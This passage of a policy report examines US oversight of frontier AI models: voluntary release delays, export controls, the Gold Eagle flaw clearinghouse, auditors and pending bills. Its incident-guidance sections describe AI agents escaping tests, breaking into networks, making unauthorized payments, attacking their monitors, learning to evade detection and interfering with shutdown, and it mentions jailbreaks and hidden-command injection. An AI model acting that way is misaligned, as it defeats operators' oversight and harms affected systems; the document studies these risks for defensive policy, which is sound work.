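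Officials need none of these laws to make a request. They can make one in an afternoon, and the company can respond without admitting that it had to. Requests are therefore the most flexible tool and the hardest to challenge in court, because there is no order for a judge to review. A company could argue that a threat turned the request into an order, but it would have to prove the threat while still dealing with the same officials over its next model.

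### Is this licensing in practice?

Section 3(c) of EO 14409 bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. The liberal Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both think the government has created a licensing system anyway. The Center describes it as "voluntary" in name only. Cato calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one, because a formal regulator would at least have to give reasons, follow rules set by Congress and hear appeals.

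The administration relies on the order's text and on the companies' freedom to decline. Its legal case is reasonable, since section 3(c) leaves export laws unchanged and nobody has identified a law that required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

Lutnick himself weakened that case by posting on X that Commerce and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by Paubox, an email-security company. About a week later the White House official denied that any such permission existed. Kessler's testimony also weakened the case. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

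The Anthropic case only partly supports the critics. For 18 days the government required a license. But Anthropic had launched both models without one, so the government acted more like a regulator recalling a car than one approving a new drug.

Anthropic had let the government test Fable for weeks, so the case suggests that cooperating with the testers doesn't protect a company if another part of the government becomes alarmed. That is more discouraging for developers than Cato's other conclusion from the case, that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic is a poor example of such retaliation because it allowed the tests, and there is no public evidence that it refused a request to fix the model before the letter arrived, which the four House members specifically asked about.

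The GPT-5.6 case is much stronger evidence for the critics. OpenAI wanted to launch but waited because officials asked it to. It reportedly let them approve its customers, and it made changes before announcing that it had the go-ahead. It also knew that Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Whatever the White House called the process, the government had most of the practical power of a licensing authority over that model.

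Two interventions are too few to call a system, though. A licensing system applies known criteria to every company, whereas the administration stopped GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5-Cyber. The best evidence for the administration's position would be a developer that refused a request, released its model and suffered no consequences, but no such case seems to be public.

### Between inaction and a shutdown

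Rasser blames much of the June episode on officials having no established procedure for checking the Amazon finding and no proportionate remedy. He proposes a new agency with legal authority to review models and order emergency measures, along with protections against capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He answers the objection that companies would capture the agency anyway by arguing that one company's unchecked claim had already determined what happened to another company's product in June.

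Congress would have to create such an agency. But several milder measures already have some precedent.

| Measure | Precedent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give the developer the evidence and a deadline for a repair | Anthropic built a filter against the Amazon technique in under three weeks | Attackers may use the flaw in the meantime |
| Block one kind of request or send it to a weaker model | Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 | The filter also stops legitimate work |
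| Limit the model to vetted organizations | GPT-5.6 in its preview, Mythos 5 from June 26 | Someone must choose them, and other defenders go without |
| Require licenses only for certain countries or users | The usual scope of the military-intelligence rule | Users can disguise who and where they are |
| Withdraw the model | Fable 5 from June 12 | Everyone loses it, including defenders |

The first two measures would have been enough to address the Amazon finding if Anthropic's account is accurate. Withdrawal works only for closed models, and it makes sense when an attack is under way and the developer can't stop it by other means.

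Officials also need some way of deciding which measure a finding deserves. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its current version has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
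- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work, and low on the second if it unlocked only one kind of task. It might score higher on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The draft doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. A sensible rule would weight the first criterion most heavily, because a technique that's easy to use but adds nothing to existing tools does little harm.

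CAISI could score the severity of a flaw, since neither the model's developer nor a competitor that reports the flaw should have the final say. CAISI can test the same technique on several companies' models, the comparison that mattered most in June.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could make export controls more predictable by identifying the technical features that concern it, then publishing a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the regular control list. Every developer could then see the threshold, and Commerce would no longer have to send private letters to one company at a time. But publishing a control wouldn't settle whether remote access is an export, so the first company subject to the control might well sue.

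The Center for American Progress would go further and accept a temporary presidential power to restrict a model, if the law required disclosure, let courts review the decision and perhaps let Congress override it. Even after losing access to its own best product, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set in statute.

Commerce could adopt some of these protections now. It could put its evidence in writing, with a classified version if necessary. Before setting a deadline, it could ask the developer which restrictions are feasible. Any emergency letter could expire after, say, 14 days unless the department renewed it and published its reasons. Officials would then have to justify keeping a model offline, instead of the developer having to negotiate its return to the market.

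## Working with companies beyond the test: early users, software flaws, incidents and auditors

A security review under EO 14409 lasts at most 30 days, but the government also has ongoing work with AI companies. Officials help choose a model's first users, run a clearinghouse for software flaws that models find, advise on incidents that models cause, and press companies to hire outside auditors. All of this is voluntary for companies, so any of these tasks can fail if too few companies cooperate.

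### Choosing a model's first users

Under section 3(b) of the order, a developer works with "the Federal Government" to select the trusted partners that get a covered model before the public does. The Federal Register text gives the aims as secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. It doesn't set selection criteria, name the agency responsible or say how to resolve disagreements. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer could in principle insist on its own list.

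The closest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. It began before the framework was final and was open only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. No list of partners under the finished framework appears to be public.

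Banks, utilities and hospitals want early access because a model that helps them find a flaw today will help attackers find it after the launch. A bank depends on cloud providers, payment companies and open-source code (software that anyone may read and reuse), and a flaw in any of these can quickly put the whole bank at risk, as Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* points out. Utilities often run custom-built control systems that they can't patch, so they need time to protect them another way. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and pumps that are in constant use.

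The head start may be too short to help many of them. GPT-5.6's partners had the model for 13 days before the public did. In a European Union survey cited in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. An organization that needed 90 days to patch would finish 11 weeks after the public launch, even if it started on the first day of the preview.

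The small operators that CISA is supposed to help under section 2(c) have the most to gain from a frontier model but are the least able to use one. A rural hospital with two IT employees would struggle to check hundreds of reported flaws. It would probably be better to give early access to the companies that supply software to hundreds of such hospitals or banks, because each repair would protect all their customers.

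Unpublished criteria could hide favoritism toward early users as well as toward developers. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened. A more ordinary case would be a bank that gets the model two weeks before its main competitor because the bank's chief executive knows the right officials. The competitor couldn't object that it met the criteria, because it wouldn't know them.

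One reason to keep the partners' names secret during a preview is that thieves could use a list to work out where to look for the model. That reason largely disappears once the model is on sale. The government could publish the criteria in advance and name the partners after the launch.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The Treasury had until July 2 to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. By then, according to the White House (2026), it had begun to receive reports of flaws and rank them by urgency.

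#### Why the Treasury leads

The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge, but the department had useful contacts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators on June 3 that he had been in touch with "all the large language model labs" and had brought their leaders together with those of the largest banks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Large banks were also among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury had already worked with banks and their regulators on a project about AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Completes AI Cybersecurity Initiative*.

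Security specialists quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were unimpressed. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA's staff instead. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that this work depends on trusting relationships, which researchers and software companies don't have with the Treasury.

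The critics are right that CISA would be the natural leader, but it has lost a third of its staff and has only an acting director. CISA also helps run Gold Eagle, so the Treasury's lead may matter most in deciding which flaws to fix first. A department that deals with banks every day could easily put a flaw in payment software ahead of one in a water system.

The Treasury's own security has also become an issue. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that four financial regulators had to defend their precautions before a House committee after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach has no known connection to Gold Eagle, but it came at an awkward time for the department, which wants companies to send in details of unfixed flaws.

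#### From discovery to disclosure

People who find a serious flaw usually follow a process called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's makers privately and give them time to write a patch. Other companies whose products contain the same code get advance notice under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date, when everyone publishes together. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) stresses that labels marking such information as confidential have no legal force.

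Gold Eagle adds an initial screening step to cope with the number of software flaws that AI now finds. It takes in reports, checks whether the flaws are real and removes duplicates, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that qualify open a case in VINCE, an older online system where the people who find flaws work out a repair with the software's makers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has done this sort of work since 1988.

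Suppose a large bank is a trusted partner for the imaginary model whose release calendar appears earlier. The bank gets the model on March 3, 2027, and the public gets it on March 16. On the bank's first day of access, the model finds a flaw in an open-source library, shared code that unpacks compressed files. Two volunteers maintain the library, and a water utility's control software uses it. The dates below are invented and optimistic.

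| Date in 2027 | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Discovery: the model finds the flaw, and the bank's engineers crash their own copy of the library to confirm it | The engineers dismiss it as a false alarm |
| March 4 | Report: the bank sends the details to Gold Eagle | The bank's lawyers worry about liability |
| March 5 | Validation: Gold Eagle reproduces the crash and merges the report with another partner's | The other partner reported elsewhere, so two teams do the same work |
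| March 6 | Coordination: the CERT center opens a case and contacts the volunteers | The center has a backlog |
| March 7–12 | Patching: the volunteers write a patch, and outside engineers help to test it | The volunteers are busy, or the patch breaks something else |
| March 13 | Advance notice: companies that use the library get the patch in confidence | Someone leaks it |
| March 15 | Disclosure: the volunteers publish the patch and a warning | Attackers study the patch to learn how the flaw works |
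| After March 15 | Installation: the water utility updates its software | It takes months, or can't update at all |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect the bank's report. When its conditions are met, the act shields companies from lawsuits over the information they share and exempts that information from public-records requests. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns that a report sent through a university's system may not count as sharing with the federal government. The law had also lapsed more than once since September 2025, and its latest extension ran only to September 30, 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official saying that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A company should therefore check that the law is in force on the day it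 reports.

K&L Gates raises another concern about confidentiality. The institute that houses the CERT center is a federally funded research center sponsored by the Defense Department, and such centers must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. The NSA is part of that department, so a software company could reasonably ask whether the agency will see its report before the patch is ready. The government could address this with a public rule against using Gold Eagle's reports for espionage.

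Delay at the CERT center is perhaps the most likely failure. Moussouris doubts that it has enough analysts and thinks reports could wait for weeks or months. If the bank's report waited three weeks, the public would have had the model for 11 days before anyone contacted the volunteers. A large collection of reports on unrepaired flaws is also an excellent target for spies, who would otherwise have to break into many companies to get the same information.

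Embargoes fail fairly often. Hackaday describes two that broke in one week in October. In one case, a researcher published a reconstruction of a flaw before the patch existed, and attacks began before most administrators knew about the flaw. AI has made such leaks more harmful, because attackers can now use it to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack within hours.

Even if nothing leaks, Gold Eagle can't make the utility install the patch, because it can coordinate repairs but not order them, according to SC Media. CISA can give orders only to civilian federal agencies, and in June it told them to patch the riskiest flaws first, according to Executive Gov. The most valuable thing Gold Eagle could send the utility is a short warning explaining which setting to change until the patch can be installed.

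#### What Gold Eagle has delivered

The administration's launch announcement did not include the number of flaws received or the names of the participating companies, and no figures appear to have been published by early December. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would take part. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful public measure would be the typical number of days between the report of a flaw and its patch.

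Gold Eagle also has competitors. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, runs a similar project called Akrites with backing from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard has started another, Athena. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's makers first and to turn to Gold Eagle when something needs national coordination. That role seems sensible, since the government knows more than private companies about what foreign hackers are targeting.

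EO 14409 doesn't connect the clearinghouse to the model reviews. When examiners test a model's hacking ability, it will sometimes find a real flaw in widely used software. The order doesn't require examiners to report that flaw to Gold Eagle, though it would be easy to make this a routine part of every review.

### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

The government long thought of AI incidents much as it did ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which an attacker targets a computer system. SecurityWeek quotes the definition CISA used in an early exercise, which covered threats to an AI system, to other systems it supports, or to the information they hold. That definition fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into someone else's network, as in the July incident at Hugging Face.

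On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance for this second kind of event. National Law Review calls it the government's first effort to inform designers and users of AI agents about reducing these risks. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. Examples include sending unauthorized messages to outsiders, making unauthorized payments and moving machinery without permission. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but didn't become one.

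Whether an event counts as a control incident depends largely on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed". An agent that obeys a command hidden on a web page by a criminal is following an instruction, even though it came from an attacker. The result may be a serious cybersecurity incident, but it isn't primarily a control incident. The company therefore has to find out why the agent acted before it can classify the event. It may prefer to blame a hidden command, because that is less embarrassing than admitting that its agent misbehaved unprompted.

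#### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | What a company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready | Give each agent only the access it needs, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitoring tools | Plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and study the evidence. 6. Stop the activity | Save the model's files, then pause similar agents |
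| Recover | 7. Check the containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with the affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly | Send victims a timeline and a record of what the agent did |

The advice is pessimistic about the agents. Companies should expect them to often find and exploit mistakes in a set-up, and should treat an agent's answers as possible attacks on the tools that monitor it. Investigators should have people verify the key facts, and should also cross-check those facts with a model from a different family.

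The guidance also addresses a problem specific to training. If a monitor detects an agent copying a password and engineers penalize whatever the monitor detects, the agent may learn to stop copying passwords, or it may learn to copy them without being detected. Under the seventh practice, a company should design its recovery so that it doesn't reward the original behavior or make the next case harder to detect.

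#### Who must hear about an incident

The guidance is voluntary, but companies must still obey existing laws, some of which require them to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA or law enforcement. After making any required reports, a company is encouraged to tell CAISI and the NSA's center for AI security about control incidents and near-misses. The guidance also recommends telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including the owners of systems it only passed through on the way to its target.

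Existing law may therefore require a report if an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network, but often won't if the developer stops the agent just before it gets out. Slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, distinguished formal reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety lessons. The October guidance mostly encourages exchanging lessons. The Super Intelligence Force's blunt demand that same month that companies report incidents sounded more like a call for formal reports.

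Reports of near-misses would be especially useful to model reviewers. If CAISI learned that an agent had nearly escaped during training, it could try to reproduce the conditions in its own test. But a developer may withhold such a report because it expects a tougher review. CAISI could encourage reporting by promising that a prompt report will not by itself lengthen a review.

The guidance may gain some force anyway. National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the guidance's definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. Under the guidance, companies should also keep detailed records of their agents' reasoning, which a plaintiff could later ask to see.

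#### A board to investigate the causes

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill by Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would work out why major cyber incidents happened, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. Its members would have to approve each investigation by majority vote, using published criteria. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, is a cosponsor.

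According to Executive Gov, the board couldn't regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The design follows American air-crash investigations, which also separate finding the cause from assigning blame. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake to an investigator who can't punish them.

The board would depend on CISA, its host, which is short of staff. A majority could also vote not to investigate in order to spare a favored company. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A board set up by statute would be harder to abolish. The bill's coverage may also be too narrow, because unauthorized payments by an AI agent might not count as a cyber incident if the agent didn't hack anything.

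### Outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which the companies police their own models. It had few public dates until December 3, when administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. CNA (2026) gives the results:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
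- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by the same day to review its compliance with the Accord.

Oddly, the auditors start a month before the companies must have the standards that an auditor would normally check them against. The board committee may meet on the first day those standards apply, when there is little compliance to review. The first useful audit is unlikely before the spring. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

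The Accord and CAISI's testing agreements cover different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but was not at the December meeting. Meta and Nvidia have joined the Accord but have no known agreement with CAISI, so an auditor might be the only outsider who regularly examines Meta's models.

#### Clearances, capacity and independence

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews, doubts that auditors can replace those reviews. In November he argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances, MeriTalk reported. An auditor without clearances can't use classified information about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers' methods. It can check whether a model refuses to discuss a nerve agent, but not whether the model has worked out a step in making one that the government keeps secret.

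The government lacks staff too, and the Accord could make this worse. If all six companies hire auditors by December 31, they will compete with CAISI for the same scarce specialists, and the companies can pay more.

Both shortages can be fixed with time and money. The government already sponsors clearances for contractors' employees, and it could do the same for a few auditors. Independence is harder to ensure, because the developer pays the auditor and can replace it. Companies also pay and can replace the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants work under detailed public standards and a regulator that can punish them. Congress could create a similar system for AI auditors by licensing them.

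Banks are a helpful comparison because they have both outside auditors and government examiners. An auditor spends months inside one bank and learns how it works in practice. Examiners make shorter visits, but they see many banks, are independent of them, and can alert officials who have the power to act.

Government testing of AI would add much the same things. CAISI can compare several companies' models, whereas an auditor that OpenAI employs can't expect Google to give it access. The government can also use secret information to judge how much a discovery matters. At the December meeting, for example, officials repeated their assessment that recent AI discoveries about encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Few people outside the intelligence agencies could check that claim, because it depends partly on what adversaries can do with the discoveries.

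Auditors can see what a 30-day review misses. They can watch how a company's own staff use a model months before its release, read the logs of a near-miss and check that engineers made a repair they had promised. Ideally, auditors would pass serious findings to CAISI, which could then spend its limited testing time on those, but no published term of the Accord requires this.

### Sharing models with Britain

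Britain's AI Security Institute, which is much larger than CAISI, could relieve some of the shortage. Developers already use it, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5.

Nothing in the published order forbids this. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, ahead of any other trusted partner. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it would normally get a covered model only after the US government's 30 days, and US officials would have a say in whether it got the model at all. If it doesn't, the developer can apparently decide for itself, unless the framework's nondisclosure terms prevent this, the open question Conner raised.

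Export controls are the more serious obstacle. As written, the license requirement in the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic also applied to British government testers, so the company would have needed a license before asking them to check the flaw that worried US officials.

The security argument for making the British wait is that a second government with a copy of the model gives thieves another target. Remote testing would reduce that risk. American agencies also trust British ones with comparable secrets. CAISI and the institute published their joint tests of Kimi K3 in July. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese bodies that month in issuing advice on disclosing software flaws.

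A developer that wants both governments to test its model should write that into its access terms before the 30 days begin. The clause could name the British institute, let it start on the same day as the US testers, and allow the two to compare results. Commerce could add a standing exemption for allied government testers to any future export-control letter.

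## Writing the arrangement into law: the choices before Congress

CAISI exists because two administrations chose to have it. Congress has funded the center but never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so a commerce secretary could probably close it without a new law. A president could also revoke EO 14409 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, which would end the NSA Director's determinations.

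Only a statute can require every developer to take part, fine those that refuse and raise reviewers' pay above the federal ceiling. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would also help it attract staff, since people are more willing to join an organization that will still exist in three years. But a law that only described CAISI's present work would do more to keep it in existence than to give it influence, because officials and companies could still ignore its findings.

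The idea predates the current administration. A 2024 Senate bill that did not pass would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

### The main bills

None of the six proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Compulsory? | Risks | Time limit | Power to block | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
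| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, within NIST | No | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear; economic security | None | None | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–32 | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Yes, for large developers | Catastrophic risks | None reported | Developers need not follow verifiers' advice | $100 million a year for CAISI, fiscal 2027–29 | Draft of June 4, 2026, not introduced |
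| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Yes | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | 30 days, plus 30 | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | None reported | Introduced November 10, 2026; in House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by a new Commerce office | Yes, for the largest developers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, above a high threshold of harm | None before release | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | None authorized | Introduced July 23, 2026; in House committees |
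| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release; CISA after an incident | Yes | Deaths, major damage, loss of control | Developers report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | None authorized | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | Loss of control, weaponization, infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | None | Only against developers that don't take part | None authorized | Introduced September 29, 2025; in Senate Commerce Committee |

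#### Making CAISI permanent

The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the House Science Committee, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests, and the center's director would have no regulatory power.

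Several smaller clauses would make a difference. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the threshold under EO 14409 is classified. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. CAISI has no such formal route today. The director could also publish evaluations but would not have to, and would still work for the Commerce Secretary, so the publication clause might not have prevented the halt in June.

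A confidentiality clause would bar every level of government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave CAISI. This could make companies more candid with examiners. But if CAISI found a model dangerous, Commerce might be unable to base a restriction on the finding. That would depend on whether a test result counts as information "shared with or provided to the Director", and a court could decide either way.

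Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, called its funding of $20 million a year "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that keeps new authorizations below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill's annual figure is less than the $27 million the administration requested for CAISI in 2027.

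The bill would let the center pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, which would help with recruitment. It would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST. The section would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, months before the funding authorization ends.

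Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed something much larger in the Great American AI Act. Their draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Large developers would have to hire one and give it access to company materials, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

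A clause in the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reports that most Democrats found the clause too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

#### Private verifiers and emergency orders

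The FRONTIER Act is one of those parts, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a developer as "very large" if it had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. Such a company would have to keep a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. No government agency would routinely test these models.

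The Commerce Secretary could, however, suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which the model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

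Those rules would address many of the complaints about the June export controls on Anthropic. The bill would also require federal officials to use this procedure whenever they restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who wanted to avoid a hearing could give a different reason for the restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign intelligence service.

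*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, identifies a more basic problem. The bill never mentions CAISI and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it creates in one line of the definitions. It authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers, but the Under Secretary would have to write the main regulations within 180 days of enactment. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

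The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

#### Compulsory review by the NSA

On the day Trump signed EO 14409, Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His alternative is the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, and to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

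The NSA would get 30 days to review a model, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

This last rule protects companies from endless reviews, but it also lets them release a model unexamined when the NSA is short of staff. It would work better if the review period began only once the developer had supplied everything the rules required, and paused during a government shutdown.

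#### Testing by the Energy Department, and shutdown orders

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the testing to the Energy Department. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would fine anyone at least $1 million a day for releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in the testing program. The department could demand the model's weights, code and training data. It would run classified tests and give the developer a report.

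The bill sets no pass mark and no timetable. A developer that had joined the program and answered every request could apparently release its model at once if the department wasn't ready to test, but repeated requests for more data could delay the release for months. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would become active regulation, and notes that it provides no new funding.

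The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), backed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is meant to ensure that developers can throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown after incidents such as unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in economic damage, or interference with a shutdown instruction. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

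Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The bill would be useful if a review missed something. But it excludes events during "structured testing", so a company whose agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's network could argue that the law didn't apply.

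### One model under two of the bills

Suppose the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act could both apply to the imaginary model due to launch publicly on March 16, 2027, and all the necessary regulations were ready. A very large developer trained the model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It is unremarkable at hacking, but it gives a trained biologist real help in growing a dangerous virus. It would probably fall below EO 14409's cyber threshold.

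| Date in 2027 | Under the American AI Security Act | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The NSA gets the model | The private verifier already has access; no agency tests the model |
| February 25 | The NSA finds the biological risk and extends its review | The verifier finds the same risk, calls it serious but not imminent and recommends a new filter |
| March 3 | The developer postpones its preview | Trusted partners get the model |
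| March 16 | The developer is still waiting | The public gets the model |
| April 2 | The NSA's time runs out | The model has been on sale for 17 days |

If the NSA had recommended a filter by April 2, the developer would generally have to install it before releasing the model. The developer could release the model without the filter if the NSA had not finished by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision about the filter would be mainly the developer's, although ignoring the verifier could lead to fines if the developer broke the law as a result.

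The outcomes would have been more alike if the verifier had thought the risk imminent. It would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. A provisional order on March 2 would have stopped the preview and lasted until April 16, and a final order that day could have kept the model offline until July 15. The NSA's review can't last that long, but waiting for a repair could take that long.

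The bills also differ on the threshold of harm. A model that could help criminals steal $300 million from small banks, without hurting anyone, would fall below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but the NSA could still recommend changes to it.

### Should reviews be compulsory?

A voluntary system is least reliable with a developer that is behind schedule or has something to hide. A company that spends a month in voluntary review may also lose customers to a competitor that skips it. If reviews were compulsory, every large developer would face the same delay.

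Developers might also get more predictable treatment. In the summer of 2026 the administration limited three models when no statute set criteria or a deadline for reviews. A company could reasonably prefer a 60-day legal limit to an open-ended request from the Commerce Secretary.

Compulsion would reduce developers' voluntary cooperation, but probably only modestly. The usual argument against it is that developers would stop volunteering extras such as their engineers' time, and a company's lawyers might make sure that it supplied only the model the law demanded. But banks face compulsory examinations and still talk to their examiners, because a confused examiner is worse for them than a well-informed one.

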